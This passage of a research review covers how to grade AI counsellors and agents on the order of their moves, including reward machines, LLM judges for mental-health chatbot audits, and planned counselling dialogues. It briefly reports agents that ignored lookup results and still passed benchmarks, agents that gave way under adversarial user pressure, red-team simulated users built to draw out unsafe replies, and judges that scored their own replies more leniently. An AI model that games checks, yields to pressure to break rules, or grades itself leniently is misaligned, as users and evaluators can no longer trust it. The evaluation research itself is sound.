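Designers normally write these machines by hand, although *RM-VLM* (2026) presents a way to build them from task descriptions in ordinary language. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine can't count how many times something has happened, because it has finitely many states and the count has no limit. It therefore can't compute the reflection-to-question ratio when conversations can be any length, even though the ratio ignores order. A precedence rule does depend on order, but the machine can check it by remembering only one fact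 about the past.

### Wrong labels and empty questions

Some customer-service labels are easy to assign because software records every tool call and its result. Others require judgement, such as whether "sure, whatever" confirms a refund. On 120 conversations used to refine CXBench's LLM judge, the judge's verdicts on process matched an expert's 88% of the time. But when the judge passed a conversation, the expert agreed only 70% of the time.

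Wrongly recording a successful identity check is an especially serious labelling error, because the machine remembers the check and passes every later disclosure. Suppose the agent never checks anyone's identity, but the labeller has a 1% chance per turn of recording a successful check. Over 20 turns, the chance of at least one false record is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Even when the labels are correct, an agent can get credit for asking a question and ignoring the answer. If V means only that the agent asked for a password, the agent can ask, disregard the reply, read out the balance and still pass. *MENTOR* (2026) found a similar problem on SOP-Bench. Agents registering patients made the required lookups, such as validating insurance, but often ignored the results and entered something else. The benchmark still accepted these runs. The paper's system prevented this with a rule that blocks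 registration unless the details match the lookups.

For identity checks, the fix is to apply the label V only when the password matches. Yu, Yin and colleagues also require each check to return an excerpt from the tool's output as evidence.

Counselling has no equivalent of a password check, so a helper can ask "How do you feel about that?" and then give the advice they had already planned, whatever the answer. A grader could require the advice to reflect the answer, but that means judging content as well as order. This requirement would also be unfair to some helpers, since the answer to a sincere question sometimes confirms that the planned advice was right.

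### Writing exceptions into the rule

A fixed order suits identity checks because they have a clear yes-or-no result and usually delay a genuine caller only briefly. In counselling, a delay can do harm. Someone who says they have taken an overdose needs to hear at once that they should call an ambulance. Someone who asks directly for advice may not want to answer questions first, and motivational interviewing (MI) coders already treat such a request as permission to give it.

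The earlier rule, "no advice before a question", was G(A → O Q). Let E mean that the user reports an emergency and W that the user asks for advice. With both exceptions, the rule becomes

G(A → O (Q ∨ E ∨ W)),

where ∨ means "or". In the state machine, E and W now lead to the state where advice is acceptable, just as Q does.

This version is still too loose because a request for advice about one problem would permit unrequested advice about everything else. The permission should lapse when the subject changes. The rule also doesn't require advice in an emergency, so a helper could respond to news of an overdose with three questions without breaking it. An adjacency rule, G(E → X S), prevents this by requiring safety advice (S) in the turn immediately after news of an emergency (E).

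Exceptions can also give people a way around the rule, since an impostor can claim an emergency as easily as a genuine customer. When Li and colleagues had a simulated user keep pressing healthcare agents to do things they weren't allowed to do, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51% to 26%. A bank might make the exception depend on the action instead of the caller's explanation. It could freeze a card for an unverified caller who reports a theft, but still refuse to read out the balance. SOPBench's format allows this, since every action has its own preconditions.

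Yu, Yin and colleagues warn that enforcing an order by blocking actions outright works badly, even in customer service, when customers change their minds or the evidence can arrive in several valid orders, though they still recommend it for irreversible actions. Unlike a bank's rule, a counselling rule can let the assistant act on the user's word that there is an emergency, because unneeded advice to call an ambulance usually does much less harm than advice that comes too late.

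## Scoring mental-health chatbots by turn and by whole conversation

A conversation between a chatbot and a depressed or paranoid user rarely follows a procedure that a program could check, so auditors tend to rely on a judge's impression of how safe the chatbot's replies were. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) grades the same conversations both as wholes and one exchange at a time, so the two kinds of score can be compared.

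The SIM-VAIL framework tests for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that seem supportive on their own reinforce a user's illness over several turns. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may keep asking whether the front door is really locked. Repeated reassurance can keep the checking going, even though each answer is kind.

### Simulated users and two judges

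Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or making the chatbot their main emotional support. One of the 30 resulting profiles was a depressed user who had been skipping therapy and wanted to hear that this was wise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to draw out unsafe replies. It talked to each of nine chatbots released in 2024 and 2025 three times per profile, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges and stopped early if the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed.

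The judges scored 39 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10. The analysis uses the 13 that three psychiatrists picked as relevant to mental health, including overall concern, therapeutic quality, reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence and downplaying symptoms. None of the 13 is about the order of the chatbot's moves.

Claude Opus 4.5 read each finished conversation and gave it one set of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each of the 6,329 exchanges separately, seeing only the user's message and the reply.

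Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the least concern on the whole-conversation scores, with a mean of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and those with OCD received the least concerning. Scores for individual exchanges rose as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a riskier period.

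### What the clinicians checked

Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 of the exchanges for how harmful the reply was. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while ratings of the same exchange by two doctors correlated at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor would, but the doctors didn't agree much with each other. Seventeen of the doctors gave no specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist.

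The doctors, like the judge, saw each exchange without the conversation before it. Their ratings support the judge's scores for isolated exchanges, but can't show whether it would have scored a reply correctly in context. The missing context may also explain some of the disagreement, as it seemed to when raters judged relevance in the film recommendation study.

Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who helped design the framework, rated 270 whole conversations and agreed well with the judge (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). These ratings are the only human check on the whole-conversation scores.

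### Why a correlation of 0.87 says little about order

Across the 810 conversations, the average exchange score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the whole-conversation score, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the conversations identically. Although an average ignores order, this correlation doesn't by itself show that a judge who reads the whole conversation gains little from seeing the order.

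However, the conversations differed greatly in how harmful the replies were. Almost any two measures of harm would rate Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less harmful than Grok 4, and easy comparisons like this raise the correlation whether or not either measure takes order into account.

A made-up example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose average exchange scores are spread evenly from 1 to 7, which gives them a variance of 3. Suppose also that the whole-conversation judge starts from this average and adds 2 points of concern whenever the chatbot advised before asking, which happens in a random half of the conversations. The penalty has a variance of 2² × ½ × ½ = 1, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two scores is

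√(3 / (3 + 1)) ≈ 0.87.

This judge's scores depend heavily on order, yet they correlate with the averages about as closely as the real scores did. The correlation could be higher still if all the chatbots made their moves in much the same order, because order would then create no differences between their scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not vary the order of moves.

The user's latest message can also reveal what came before. If a user writes, "So you agree that my neighbours are watching me," a judge can guess what the chatbot has been saying. Simulated users who build on each reply therefore give the exchange judge some of the history it is not supposed to see.

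The comparison also changes both the level of scoring and the model that does it. One of the scoring models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also among the nine chatbots tested. In a separate check, models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning on average than other models did. Self-scoring probably made little difference here, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations were close to the lowest possible score.

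The correlation fits less well with the paper's claim that harm which builds up over a conversation is "largely invisible" to filters that check single responses. A judge that read one exchange at a time ranked the conversations much as the whole-conversation judge did. It had the user's message and a detailed mental-health rubric, which an ordinary filter may not have, so much of the harm may be detectable in single exchanges by a judge with that information. Repetition is harder to catch this way because a fifth reassurance can read just like the first, but counting the reassurances would catch it without any information about their order.

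### Adding the earlier conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their exchange scores don't show how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply. For future work, they propose scoring each exchange together with all or part of the conversation before it, but warn that this would need many more judge calls with long inputs.

The median conversation had eight exchanges. A judge that scores each exchange separately reads eight in total, while one that rereads the conversation so far each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36, or n(n + 1)/2 for n exchanges. The total amount of text may rise less steeply, because the judge needs the rubric of about 5,000 words either way. Showing the judge only the latest three exchanges would reduce the total to 21, but then it couldn't check whether the chatbot had asked a question earlier.

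Whether a reply is good can depend heavily on the earlier turns. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that removing those turns materially changed an AI system's answer to the same final message in an estimated 44.7% of cases. The study tested answers, not grades, but a judge that sees only the final message lacks the same information.

Leaving context out can also be useful. Weilnhammer and colleagues wanted a change in the score to reflect a change in the chatbot's immediate behaviour. A judge that rereads the whole conversation might keep marking down good replies because of one terrible reply near the start. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) addresses a related problem by instructing its judge, which gives one score to a complete four-turn interaction, to reason chronologically. The judge must not hold later information against a reply that was reasonable at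 the time, and must update its assessment when a new risk appears.

SIM-VAIL did use earlier context in one experiment. In about 500 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply that scored at least 7 for concern, rewrote it to be safer, and let both versions of the conversation continue. The judge then scored the chatbot's next reply using the preceding conversation as context, and the score for concern was lower after the rewrite. Over five further exchanges, scored without context, concern stayed about 0.4 points lower. This shows that an early reply affects later ones, but the experiment changed the content of the chatbot's replies rather than their order.

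### Scores that form a curve

The order of turns can also matter when a grader combines turn scores. In *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a user and report the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions at every turn. They converted these reports into one score per turn and summarised the curve of scores by the area under it, the share of steps at which the score improves, and its overall slope.

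Suppose a user's scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one conversation and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in another. Both conversations have an average of 5 and an area of 15 under straight lines joining the points. But the score rises by 2 at each step in the first and falls by 2 at each step in the second, so a measure based on slopes or steps distinguishes recovery from decline. It still describes only the order of the user's states, so a grader can't tell from the curve whether the helper asked questions before giving advice.

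### Following one topic at a time

A judge can also read a whole conversation and score it at each point. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test AI mediators, which step into disputes between two or three simulated parties. It measures how close the parties are to agreement on each topic of the dispute.

An earlier method, ProMediate, scores every topic at every turn. Suppose two people are arguing about pay and working hours. While they discuss hours, the judge must still score pay and may be swayed by irrelevant remarks. In SoCRATES, the judge reads the finished dialogue, finds the turns that are relevant to pay, and scores agreement on pay from 1 to 5 at those turns only. At all other turns, the previous score carries forward.

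| Method | Correlation with experts throughout the dispute | Correlation with experts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Topic by topic (SoCRATES) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Every topic at every turn (ProMediate) | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Non-expert human raters | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The new method's correlation is more than double ProMediate's during the dispute and a little less than double at the end. The "experts" were two graduate students, supervised by a researcher trained in negotiation. The students and the new method both carried a score forward when nobody mentioned the topic. This shared rule favours the new method and may account for part of the improvement.

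These correlations show that the judge can follow the parties' agreement, but not that it can recognise good mediation or a good order of moves. Yun and colleagues calculate the mediator's contribution from the agreement scores. Their most order-dependent measure, timeliness, gives credit for speaking soon after agreement drops. Two mediators, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, scored highest on timeliness but had the smallest effects on final agreement. They spoke at almost a third of the opportunities, about twice as often as some of the others, so they were often speaking soon after a drop anyway.

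Timeliness scores also depended heavily on the judge model. When Yun and colleagues used a different judge, the two sets of results correlated at 0.41 for timeliness, compared with 0.79 for the gain in final agreement. Two judges who disagree about which turn a drop happened on will give different timeliness scores, even if they agree about how the dispute ended.

### An earlier comparison with human raters

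Researchers had to choose between rating turns and rating whole conversations even before LLM judges were common. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare the chatbot BlenderBot with three variants. One tended to give shorter replies, one was a much smaller model, and one was not trained on conversation datasets.

In one method, workers chatted and chose between two replies at every turn. In another, they read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. In the remaining two, they chatted with a single chatbot, marked each reply as they went, and rated the whole conversation at the end. The table shows how often workers preferred BlenderBot to each variant. Since Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be better, a higher figure suggests a more sensitive method.

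| Variant | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Marking single replies | Rating one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing between replies worked best when one of the models compared was the variant without conversation training, whose replies often made little sense. Smith and colleagues suggest that the problem with such replies is obvious to someone in the middle of a chat but less so to someone reading a transcript. Whole-conversation methods were slightly better at detecting the effect of model size.

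The workers who chose between replies had taken part in the conversation and knew everything said so far, while those who chose between conversations had only read them. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because the same people gave both ratings. In those columns, the whole-conversation rating separated the models better for all three variants, and also when workers judged how human or interesting the chatbot was. But the two ratings used different scales, and the models didn't differ specifically in the order of their moves.

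Late replies in the conversation predicted workers' final ratings better than early ones, possibly because workers remembered them better. This complicates any test of whether a judge takes order into account. If moving the advice to the end changes a conversation's grade, the judge may be responding to the fact that questions now come first, or it may be giving extra weight to the ending.

### A test with reordered conversations

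Telling a judge to consider order doesn't guarantee that it will. The prompt for the whole-dialogue judge in *CounselTraj* lists premature advice among the faults to penalise, but judges can miss much cruder faults. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed replies in conversations about health so that the judge's verdict should also reverse, but the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 cases.

The direct test is to grade pairs of conversations that contain the same exchanges in different sequences. Two recent studies shuffled turns, but neither measured whether a judge prefers a good order of moves. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether shuffling changed models' answers. On one benchmark, the models almost never answered correctly even without shuffling, so the result meant little. On two synthetic benchmarks, shuffling changed 8.5% to 18.5% of answers. *Data Selection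 for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* shuffled training dialogues and found that the resulting models mainly became worse at building on earlier turns. *RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on paired conversations, but the planted flaw is always within a single reply.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) shows why the pairs matter by planting faults in correct runs of a customer-service agent, such as a refund issued without checking eligibility. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged every correct run. A larger model, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it hadn't detected the faults. When given every step and told to check each one, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. In the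 refund example, however, the eligibility check was missing rather than late.

For counselling, a researcher could write short conversations whose exchanges make sense in either order, like the session about drinking that ran backwards. One version would put the questions before the advice, and the other would put the advice first. Each reply would stay with the message it answers, so as a control, a judge scoring isolated exchanges should give both versions the same average, apart from random variation. Both versions should also end with the same exchange, so that a preference for strong endings can't explain a difference in scores.

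Moving exchanges around often forces small changes in wording, such as removing "as you said". *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) handles a similar problem by comparing shuffled sentences with harmless rewrites of the same text. Here, a third version could keep the good order but change the wording at least as much as the reordering did. A fourth could swap two questions whose order doesn't matter, to check whether the judge penalises every rearrangement. Baldo and colleagues' classifier agrees with psychologists about as well as psychologists agree with each other, so it could help confirm that all the versions contain the same moves.

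Experts should grade the conversations without knowing what the study is about. Each should see only one version of a conversation, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. Several experts should grade each version, because the doctors in SIM-VAIL agreed so little. For each pair of versions, the researcher subtracts the grade for the bad order from the grade for the good one, separately for the experts and the judge. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 125 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point.

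If the experts prefer the good order but the judge grades both versions alike, the judge is missing something that matters to experts. If the experts also grade both versions alike, the judge is not wrong, and order is no reason to use a longer context. But as in Feng's experiment, keeping the advice fixed may hide part of the benefit of asking first.

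## Planned and random sequences of moves in AI counselling

A judge's failure to notice premature advice matters only if AI counsellors give it. Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, using a method called BOLT. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 act as therapists, and an automatic classifier labelled the models' replies using a set of 13 moves. They compared the models with human therapists in 259 MI sessions. Earlier researchers had rated 155 of these sessions as good and 104 as poor.

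All four models offered solutions more often than the average human therapist, by 8.5 to 31.9 percentage points. Human therapists offered them more often in the poor sessions than in the good ones. When clients shared negative emotions, three of the models offered solutions 14 to 18 points more often than human therapists did.

BOLT measures order by the turn in which each move first appears. Therapists in the good sessions first reflected clients' emotions 5.3 turns earlier than therapists in the poor sessions. GPT-4 and the larger Llama first offered solutions 0.5 and 0.9 turns earlier than the average human. Three of the models first made concrete plans 1.8 to 3.2 turns earlier than the average human. Three first reassured clients that their feelings were normal 1.0 to 2.3 turns later.

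However, a more frequent move will usually also appear sooner. GPT-4 offered solutions in about 48% of its replies and the average human in about 16%. If both had offered them at random through a long session, GPT-4's first solution would have come around the second reply (1/0.48) and the human's around the sixth (1/0.16). Frequency alone could therefore make GPT-4's first solution come about four replies earlier, much more than the half turn that Chiu and colleagues measured. BOLT is good evidence that these models advised too much, but weak evidence that they preferred to advise early.

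Newer models may have the opposite fault. When Baldo and colleagues had three 2026 models continue real therapy sessions, the models asked questions in 64.4% of their turns, compared with 27.4% for the human clinicians at the same points. The models planned action about as often as the clinicians did. The prompt partly explains the high rate of questions, because it instructed the models to do one thing per turn and allowed a turn to consist of only a question. When the models ran whole sessions with simulated clients, they asked questions in 46% of their turns.

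Models still give advice early, though. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), experts reviewed how models respond to ruptures, which are strains in the relationship between client and therapist. The experts most often complained that the models moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it.

### Planning a session's moves

Real counselling transcripts are private, so developers often train AI counsellors on invented dialogues, which tend to be short. *CounselTraj*, by Zhiyang Qi and Michimasa Inaba, describes how to lengthen them by first planning the whole sequence of moves. The short dialogues come from three Chinese datasets, SmileChat, CPsyCounD and PsyDTCorpus, which average 6, 8 and 18 exchanges. Sessions in KokoroChat, a Japanese collection of hour-long text role-plays between trained counsellors, average about 36.

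Qi and Inaba learned their sequences from 1,006 of KokoroChat's 6,589 sessions. Each of the 1,006 had at least 80 utterances and a score of at least 80 out of 100. According to *Beyond Reflection* (2026), the person playing the client sets the score by rating 20 items from 0 to 5. The score therefore reflects how much a role-player approved of the session and doesn't measure whether anyone's life improved.

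Language models labelled each utterance as one of 11 moves for counsellors or 14 for clients. To check the labels, two crowdworkers labelled five dialogues for each role. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for counsellors' moves and 0.58 for clients', and the models agreed with each worker almost as well, at about 0.65 and 0.55. A second person would therefore dispute many of the labels in the sequences.

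The model that had labelled the clients' utterances also condensed each session into a short Chinese dialogue, in the style of the invented ones. Qi and Inaba trained a planner, based on the language model Qwen3-8B, to predict the full session's sequence of moves from the short version. Given a new short dialogue, the planner builds a sequence one move at a time, alternating between counsellor and client. It scores each possible next move a as

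S(a) = 4.0 M + 0.08 log p₁ + 0.12 log p₂ + 0.01 log p₃ + 1.18 C + 0.50 F − 1.85 R + 0.52 V.

M measures how likely the move is according to the trained model, given the short dialogue and the recent moves. The three probabilities, taken from KokoroChat, are how common the move is at that stage of a session (p₁), how often it follows the previous move (p₂), and how common it is for that speaker overall (p₃). C is a bonus for suiting the dialogue's content, and F is a bonus for suiting the phase of the session. R penalises repeated patterns, and V rewards moves that haven't appeared recently.

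The planner takes the highest-scoring move if it scores more than 0.48 above the second-best. Otherwise it picks at random among the leading moves, favouring those with higher scores. For example, if a reflection scored −3.1 and an open question −3.3, either could come next.

Qi and Inaba wrote the rules for C and F by hand. Early in a session, the phase bonus favours open questions and reflections. Suggestions get a bonus only later, and a separate rule excludes them when they would be premature. The plans therefore reflect both the researchers' view of good order and what counsellors did in the role-plays.

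Finally, a language model writes the long dialogue from the short one and the plan, and may depart from the plan to keep the conversation natural. When Qi and Inaba relabelled the finished dialogues, 57.7% of the moves matched the plan in the right order. Labelling errors lower this figure, but some moves are so common that even an unrelated plan would match part of a dialogue. Qi and Inaba don't report how large that part would be.

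### Borrowed plans and fitted plans

To test the method, Qi and Inaba took 200 short dialogues from each dataset and compared six versions of each dialogue. Two LLM judges saw all six versions together, in random order, and scored each from 0 to 5 for completeness, the quality of the counsellor's interventions, and the client's engagement. The table shows the mean of the three scores.

| Version | SmileChat | CPsyCounD | PsyDTCorpus | All 600 |
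|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original short dialogue | 1.93 | 1.90 | 3.24 | 2.36 |
| Expanded without a plan | 2.49 | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.43 |
| Plan borrowed from another dialogue | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 3.41 |
| Plan from an untrained model | 3.29 | 3.58 | 3.97 | 3.61 |
| The same, shown three example plans | 3.71 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 3.87 |
| Plan fitted by the trained planner | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.18 | 4.24 |

The borrowed plan, which was made for somebody else's problem, controls for the benefit of having any plan. Like a fitted plan, it gives the dialogue an opening, a middle and a close, with a normal variety of moves. A fitted plan scores 1.81 points higher than expansion without a plan, and a borrowed plan scores 0.98 points higher, which is more than half of the improvement.

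A borrowed plan provides most of the gain in completeness that a fitted plan does, but less than half of the gain in the quality of interventions. Averaged over the three datasets, the completeness score is 2.38 without a plan, 3.72 with a borrowed plan and 4.27 with a fitted one. The corresponding scores for the quality of interventions are 2.40, 3.16 and 4.23.

Qi and Inaba's "random" plans aren't randomly ordered. Each was made for another short dialogue, so it should also tend to put exploration before advice. The 0.83-point gap between these borrowed plans and fitted plans therefore doesn't measure the difference between a bad order and a good one.

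The gap may also reflect which moves each plan contains, not just their order. Suppose the fitted plan for the woman who missed a promotion is reflection, question, reflection, advice. A plan borrowed from a man who wanted to understand his panic attacks might be question, information, question, advice. If the first plan produces a better conversation, that may be because it contains two reflections, whatever their position.

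A cleaner test would shuffle the fitted plan, for example into advice, reflection, question, reflection, so that only the order of the moves changes. The researcher would have to relabel the finished dialogues, because a model that may depart from the plan could move the advice back to the end.

The scoring may also favour planned dialogues in general. The judges' definition of completeness includes a natural opening, gradual development and an appropriate close, which the planner is designed to provide. Their instructions mention move labels in brackets, which only the planned versions would contain. If the labels stayed in the text, judges could tell which versions had followed a plan. This couldn't explain the gap between borrowed and fitted plans, since both kinds would have labels.

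### What human readers preferred

Three psychology undergraduates compared 50 pairs of original and expanded dialogues from each dataset, without knowing which was which. They preferred the expanded version in 75.3% of judgments for SmileChat, 76.0% for CPsyCounD and 71.3% for PsyDTCorpus.

They also compared 50 expanded SmileChat dialogues with dialogues of similar length from professional counselling books. The expanded dialogues won 28% of these judgments, tied 26% and lost 46%. The students never compared fitted plans with borrowed ones, so the evidence that fitting matters comes only from LLM judges.

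Qi and Inaba also tested whether planned dialogues make better training data. They trained one copy of a model on 1,000 dialogues expanded without a plan and another on 1,000 expanded with one, then had an LLM judge grade 600 replies from each. The average grade was 2.80 without plans and 3.03 with them. They didn't train a copy on dialogues with borrowed plans, so the difference might come from having any plan rather than a fitted one. The judge also graded only single replies, and it was the same model that had written the training dialogues.

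### Empathy, question, empathy, question

Qi and Inaba wanted plans partly because counsellors in synthetic dialogues keep repeating the same pattern of showing empathy and then asking a question. In PsyDTCorpus, 67.4% of counsellors' utterances end in a question mark, and in CPsyCounD 43.9% do. This is a rough measure of the pattern, since an utterance can end in a question mark without showing empathy first. Qi and Inaba also give no matching figure for human counsellors.

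In one example from PsyDTCorpus, a woman feels guilty about her boyfriend's surprise gifts. All ten of the counsellor's replies end in a question, and most begin by praising, thanking or reassuring her, as in "That is very normal" and "That is a wonderful idea". The counsellor first makes a concrete suggestion in the seventh reply, after she has asked for one.

The steps are in a good order. The counsellor acknowledges before asking and asks before advising, so the conversation satisfies "no advice before a question". A grader who sees one exchange at a time could reasonably give every reply a high mark, making the total score excellent. Only someone who reads several replies together would notice that the counsellor is following a formula.

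A counsellor can also keep following a formula after it has stopped making sense. In an example from CPsyCounD, the client is upset about how a friend is dividing up shares in a restaurant. Near the end, the counsellor proposes to start by understanding the client's inner needs and asks what the client expects from an ideal marriage, although nothing earlier in the conversation was about marriage.

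Instructions can also lead a model to make empty moves. The prompt in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* that requires two paraphrases before each question also requires the model to ask every question on its list, even if it thinks it already has the answer. A model that obeys will always paraphrase before asking, but some of its questions will have no purpose.

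Models also repeat themselves with real users. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a move used in one reply reappears in the next. The rate was 0.50 to 0.56 for three older models, including GPT-4, and 0.27 for human supporters. Users whose chatbot repeated itself more were less willing to talk to it again, although the correlation was modest (−0.29).

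The pattern occurs within single replies too. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes a template that starts with paraphrasing and validation, then moves to advice or information. It fits 88% to 92% of the replies from three models. Feng's experiments favoured comfort before advice, so a grader who rewarded that order would find little to correct in these replies.

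Zhan and colleagues trained models to vary their moves by rewarding each reply for its empathy and for differing from the previous reply. This reduced repetition by 26% in the larger of their two models. But because the reward compares only neighbouring replies, a counsellor who alternated between reflecting and asking for an hour would still be rewarded for variety.

It's unclear how much CounselTraj breaks the pattern. Its labels allow only one move per utterance, so a reply that shows empathy and then asks a question may count only as a question. Qi and Inaba also don't report how many counsellor utterances in their finished dialogues end in a question mark.

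### Clients who tell everything at once

Synthetic clients make the formula easier to follow. In KokoroChat, clients' messages start short, get longer as the session develops and then shorten again. In the synthetic datasets, clients' messages are longest at the start and then shrink, which suggests that clients tell most of their story immediately. The same happens in PsyDial-D4, which keeps real counsellors' words but has a language model rewrite the client's, so the model-written clients are a likely cause.

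| Client's utterances | KokoroChat | SmileChat | CPsyCounD | PsyDTCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers and brief acknowledgements | 25.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Requests for advice or guidance | 1.3% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 5.4% |

Counsellors play the clients in KokoroChat, so these clients may not behave quite like real ones either. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared simulated smokers with real ones. Simulated clients given only a profile revealed as much as 20% of its non-persona details within the first few turns, far more than real people did. *PatientAct* (2026), which describes another way to simulate clients, says that simulated clients' readiness to disclose and agree is a widely documented problem.

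When a client discloses the details early, a counsellor has much less reason to ask questions before advising. If the woman explains the missed promotion in her first message, says that her manager has left and asks what to do, a question can reveal little more, and she has already given permission for advice. If a model is trained on many such conversations, in which counsellors ask questions whose answers change nothing, it may learn to end replies with a question without learning what the question is for.

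CounselTraj tries to slow clients down by planning their moves as well, and by telling the model that writes the dialogue to let them hesitate or disagree. But the planner may still make clients too positive towards the end, a fault that Qi and Inaba criticise in synthetic clients. Its phase bonus favours agreement, positive emotion and thanks from clients late in the session, and every plan ends with the client thanking the counsellor.

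### A schedule for both speakers

Planning the client's moves in advance creates another difficulty. If the plan has the client agree at step 40, she agrees whether or not the counsellor has said anything helpful. The conversation can have a realistic overall shape even though neither speaker is responding to the other.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, measured this responsiveness in ten sets of counselling dialogues, not including CounselTraj's. They calculated how much the counsellor's move helps predict the client's next level of distress when the current level is already known. They also controlled for the stage of the conversation, because the counsellor's moves and the client's distress can both change as a conversation progresses without either responding to the other.

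They then tried to improve synthetic dialogues by describing the missing features in the prompt. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with a more detailed one. The human figures below come from chats with trained peer supporters.

| Measure | Original prompt | Detailed prompt | Human chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point at which distress first lifts (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
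| Conversations that end positively | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Information in the counsellor's move about the client's next state (bits) | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |

The detailed prompts brought the timing of recovery noticeably closer to the human pattern, but responsiveness rose only to a third of the human level. Three newer models also failed to close much of that gap. Gong and colleagues tested only prompts, so a trained planner might do better. But CounselTraj's planner fixes every move before the conversation starts, so it can't adapt the counsellor's next move to what the client says.

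## Rewarding a question for what follows from it

Instead of planning every move in advance, developers can let a model choose each move during the conversation and train it on how well its choices turn out. But the usual way of training chatbots makes asking a question look like a poor choice.

Developers commonly have annotators read a conversation so far and rank several possible next replies. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the highest-ranked ones. Suppose the woman who missed a promotion asks an AI assistant to write an email to her manager requesting a meeting. The assistant could reply with a polished email or ask, "Is this the manager who made the decision?" The annotator will probably prefer the email because it looks finished, without ever learning that the manager left last month, which the woman hasn't mentioned yet.

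### Waiting for the next answer

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed letting annotators answer the model's question and read its next reply before ranking any responses. They tested this on short factual questions, with simulated annotators. Their datasets contained several people's answers to the same question, and the researchers treated each distinct answer as the one a different user wanted. A language model given that answer simulated each user.

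Suppose many users ask about "football", and half of them mean the American game. A direct answer about one sport satisfies half of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean, then giving each user the right answer, scores 1. If everyone means the same sport, both replies can score 1, and the direct answer is preferred so that the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

The researchers measured results by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers it found. A Llama 3 model trained to ask first scored 31.5. After further training with an existing reward model, built from rankings of single replies, it scored 30.9. With training on the delayed rankings instead, it scored 36.5. Another version, which could choose whether to ask, asked 57% of the time and scored 29.1, compared with 24.8 for a model that always answered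 directly.

However, asking also raised scores on questions with only one correct answer, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the answers and may have raised the scores by giving hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but could have missed weaker hints. Real people who ask a factual question usually can't give such hints.

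### Several possible futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. Let h be the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and u a possible reply. The assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation from u several times, producing continuations f₁ to fₖ. The value of the reply is the average score of the resulting conversations:

V(u | h) ≈ (1/k) Σ R(h, u, fᵢ).

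The score R has three parts:

R = success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

Success measures how well the final product matches a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. Each token, a word fragment that the user reads or writes, carries a penalty of λ, up to a total of 1. An LLM judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues used three continuations per reply and stopped each after at most two further exchanges, so some of the conversations they scored were unfinished.

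In the email example, suppose a judge who sees only the reply scores the email 0.8 for helpfulness and the question 0.2. The continuations might go as follows, with invented scores and λ = 0.0005.

| Reply | What happens next | Success | Cost | Engagement | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
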